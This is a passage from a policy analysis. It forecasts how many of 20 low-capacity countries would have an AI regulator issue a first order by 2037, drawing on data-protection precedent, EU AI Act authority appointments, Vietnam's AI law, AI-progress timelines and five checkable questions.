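### Adjusting for what is different about AI

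The figures so far assume that AI oversight would follow the same path as data protection, but six differences could change the forecast. The adjustment for each is a judgement, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own number and redo the multiplication.

The countries that ITU helped had no GDPR to copy until three years after the help ended. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, so the 20 countries would have a law to copy from the start. This raises the chance of a law by 2037 from 70% to 80%.

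A government can assign AI oversight to an existing regulator, as Rwanda and Zimbabwe did with data protection. This raises the chance of a staffed authority from 63% to 75%. With monitoring and a protected budget, the chance rises from 80% to 90%.

Few AI developers have assets or licences in small countries. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. But a regulator can send its first order to a local user of a foreign model, so this reduces the estimated chance of an order by only a fifth.

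**Harms that nobody reports.** An AI regulator would get fewer useful complaints than Kenya's data regulator does. This calls for the largest cut, 30%.

AI companies can pay more than any government for people who can test models. This lowers the estimate by only 10%, because a regulator may not need a specialist to issue its first order against a local organisation.

Shared tests raise the estimate by 30%, because a regulator can start from a fault that another country's institute has already found. Cai and Guan recommend that countries recognise one another's testing tools, which would make this easier. The increase would be larger if any regulator in a low-capacity state were known to have acted on a foreign AI test.

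The table applies the adjustments in turn and shows the expected number of countries with a first order by 2037.

| After adjusting for | Help alone | With monitoring and a protected budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (data protection record) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A law to copy | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Regulators that already exist | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Developers abroad, without licences | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Harms that nobody reports | 1.1 | 3.2 |
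| Pay | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Shared tests | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The adjustments nearly cancel out, so the final figures are close to the starting ones. This is partly luck, and other reasonable judgements could put the forecast for help alone at one country or three. The order of the rows does not affect the result.

The cut for hidden harms is also the one a programme could do most to reduce. If paying for regulators to run their own investigations removed the cut entirely, the forecast would rise to about 1.9 countries for help alone and 5.4 with the other additions.

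For 2032, a ready-made law matters more because it could save years of waiting. If it raised the chance of a law from 20% to 40%, and the other adjustments applied in proportion, the expected number of orders would still be about 0.3.

### Early evidence from AI laws

The best early test of how fast governments appoint AI regulators comes from the EU. Its member states, most of them rich, were legally required to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities act against AI systems that break the rules, and notifying authorities approve the private bodies that certify some AI systems.

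At most six of the 27 EU states named both authorities the AI Act requires by the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine had named both by 17 June 2026, more than ten months late, but three of these, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, did so through laws that took effect only after the deadline. Another 12 states had a draft law, an announcement or just one authority, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed neither.

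Two other counts also show that governments were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. *Ready, set, regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) found that by September 2025 only seven states had set up the single office that companies and the European Commission are supposed to contact.

These governments had lawyers and money, and the European Commission can begin legal proceedings against a state that fails to name a market surveillance authority. Most also planned to use existing regulators, and Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies. Using existing agencies therefore doesn't guarantee speed, and neither does outside pressure, at least in the first year. This evidence supports the low forecast for 2032 but challenges the 2037 forecast less, because a delay of a year or two matters much less over ten years. Dropping the adjustment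 for existing regulators would lower the 2037 figure for help alone from 1.3 to 1.1.

Vietnam has the clearest example of a binding AI law among low- and middle-income countries. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology leads its enforcement. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law* (2026) reports that by July the government had listed 46 high-risk systems for closer supervision.

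Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month pause. The law started on time but gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). No penalties under the law are known so far, which is unsurprising while those periods are still running.

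Vietnam passed its own AI law less than two years after the EU provided a model, much faster than the countries that ITU helped. That supports the adjustment for having a law to copy. But Vietnam has a large market and a government that can pass laws when it chooses, so it is a poor guide to Lesotho. Kazakhstan also passed an AI law in 2025, and other countries may have done so since.

AI laws in Africa are still drafts. Akintaro (2026), in *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws*, reports that Nigeria, Angola, Morocco and Namibia were moving towards binding AI laws in April 2026. Namibia's case is discouraging because its AI bill is still in draft alongside the long-delayed data protection bill, according to The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025).

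Countries are adopting AI strategies faster than they are setting up regulators. More than 80 countries had advanced AI strategies or legislation by mid-2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*. The African Union's own AI strategy calls for independent oversight institutions that can hold both governments and companies to account. Research ICT Africa warns that states often regulate the same systems they use.

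### Comparing the delay with AI progress

The forecast is worrying mainly because AI may change a great deal before most of these regulators act. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed it down. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, it would be within a year of the 20 countries joining the programme, when hardly any would have an AI law.

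A slower forecast would leave more time, but not enough for most of the countries to issue an order. In a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. By then, at the unadjusted rate, about three of the 20 countries would have issued an order. Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a later median date, 2050, for AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. ITU's record is too short to show how many countries would be enforcing their laws by then.

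A programme that begins with a new law is therefore a poor way to prepare for the fast forecast. Any action a low-capacity state takes on AI in the next two or three years will have to rely on powers that its regulators and purchasing departments already have. The UN fund aims to move countries up one tier of AI capacity in two to four years. That may be enough time to provide computers and courses, but on this record it would be far too little for enforcement.

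Fast progress in AI could also make the old record a worse guide. By helping to write tests, sort complaints and draft orders, capable AI systems could do much of the work for which a small regulator now lacks staff. The forecast could then be much too low if a lack of skill holds regulators back, but better tools would make little difference if regulators fear a minister or lack interest in enforcing.

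### Five questions that would change the estimate

Anyone should be able to check the answer to each question below by the date given. The chances are judgements. The effects for Zimbabwe, Jamaica and Liberia apply to the unadjusted forecast of three orders among 20 countries after 13 years. The effects for the other two questions apply to the adjusted forecast of 1.3 orders by 2037.

1. **Will Zimbabwe's regulator publish a binding order against a named organisation, or win a conviction, by 31 December 2027?** It said its compulsory inspections would begin with organisations that hold a lot of sensitive data, such as financial institutions and healthcare providers, according to Telecompaper's *Potraz begins mandatory data protection inspections across Zimbabwe*. The chance is about 35%. A yes would raise the forecast from 3.0 countries to 4.6.
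2. **Will Jamaica's information commissioner issue a first binding order by 31 July 2028?** That is when the office's two extra years run out. The chance is about 35%, and a yes would have the same effect as one in Zimbabwe. If both countries acted, the forecast would double to about six.
3. **Will Liberia have a data protection authority with a head and investigators by 31 August 2028?** The chance is about 45%. A yes would barely change the forecast, because Liberia would be one more country with an authority but no orders. A no would make Liberia look like Lesotho, and would strengthen the argument that some governments stop once they have a law.
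4. **Will Vietnam penalise a named organisation under its AI law by 1 March 2028?** The chance is about 50%. A yes would justify halving the cuts for foreign developers and hidden harms, which would raise the forecast from 1.3 countries to 1.8. A penalty against a foreign developer would justify a larger increase than one against a local company.
5. **Will a regulator in a low-capacity state issue an order that relies on another country's AI test by 31 December 2029?** The chance is about 20%. A yes would justify doubling the increase for shared tests, and would raise the forecast to about 1.6.

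If Zimbabwe or Jamaica answered no, the total would not change, because both are already counted as countries without an order. The answer would still weaken the delay argument, because both regulators have said when they expect to start enforcing.
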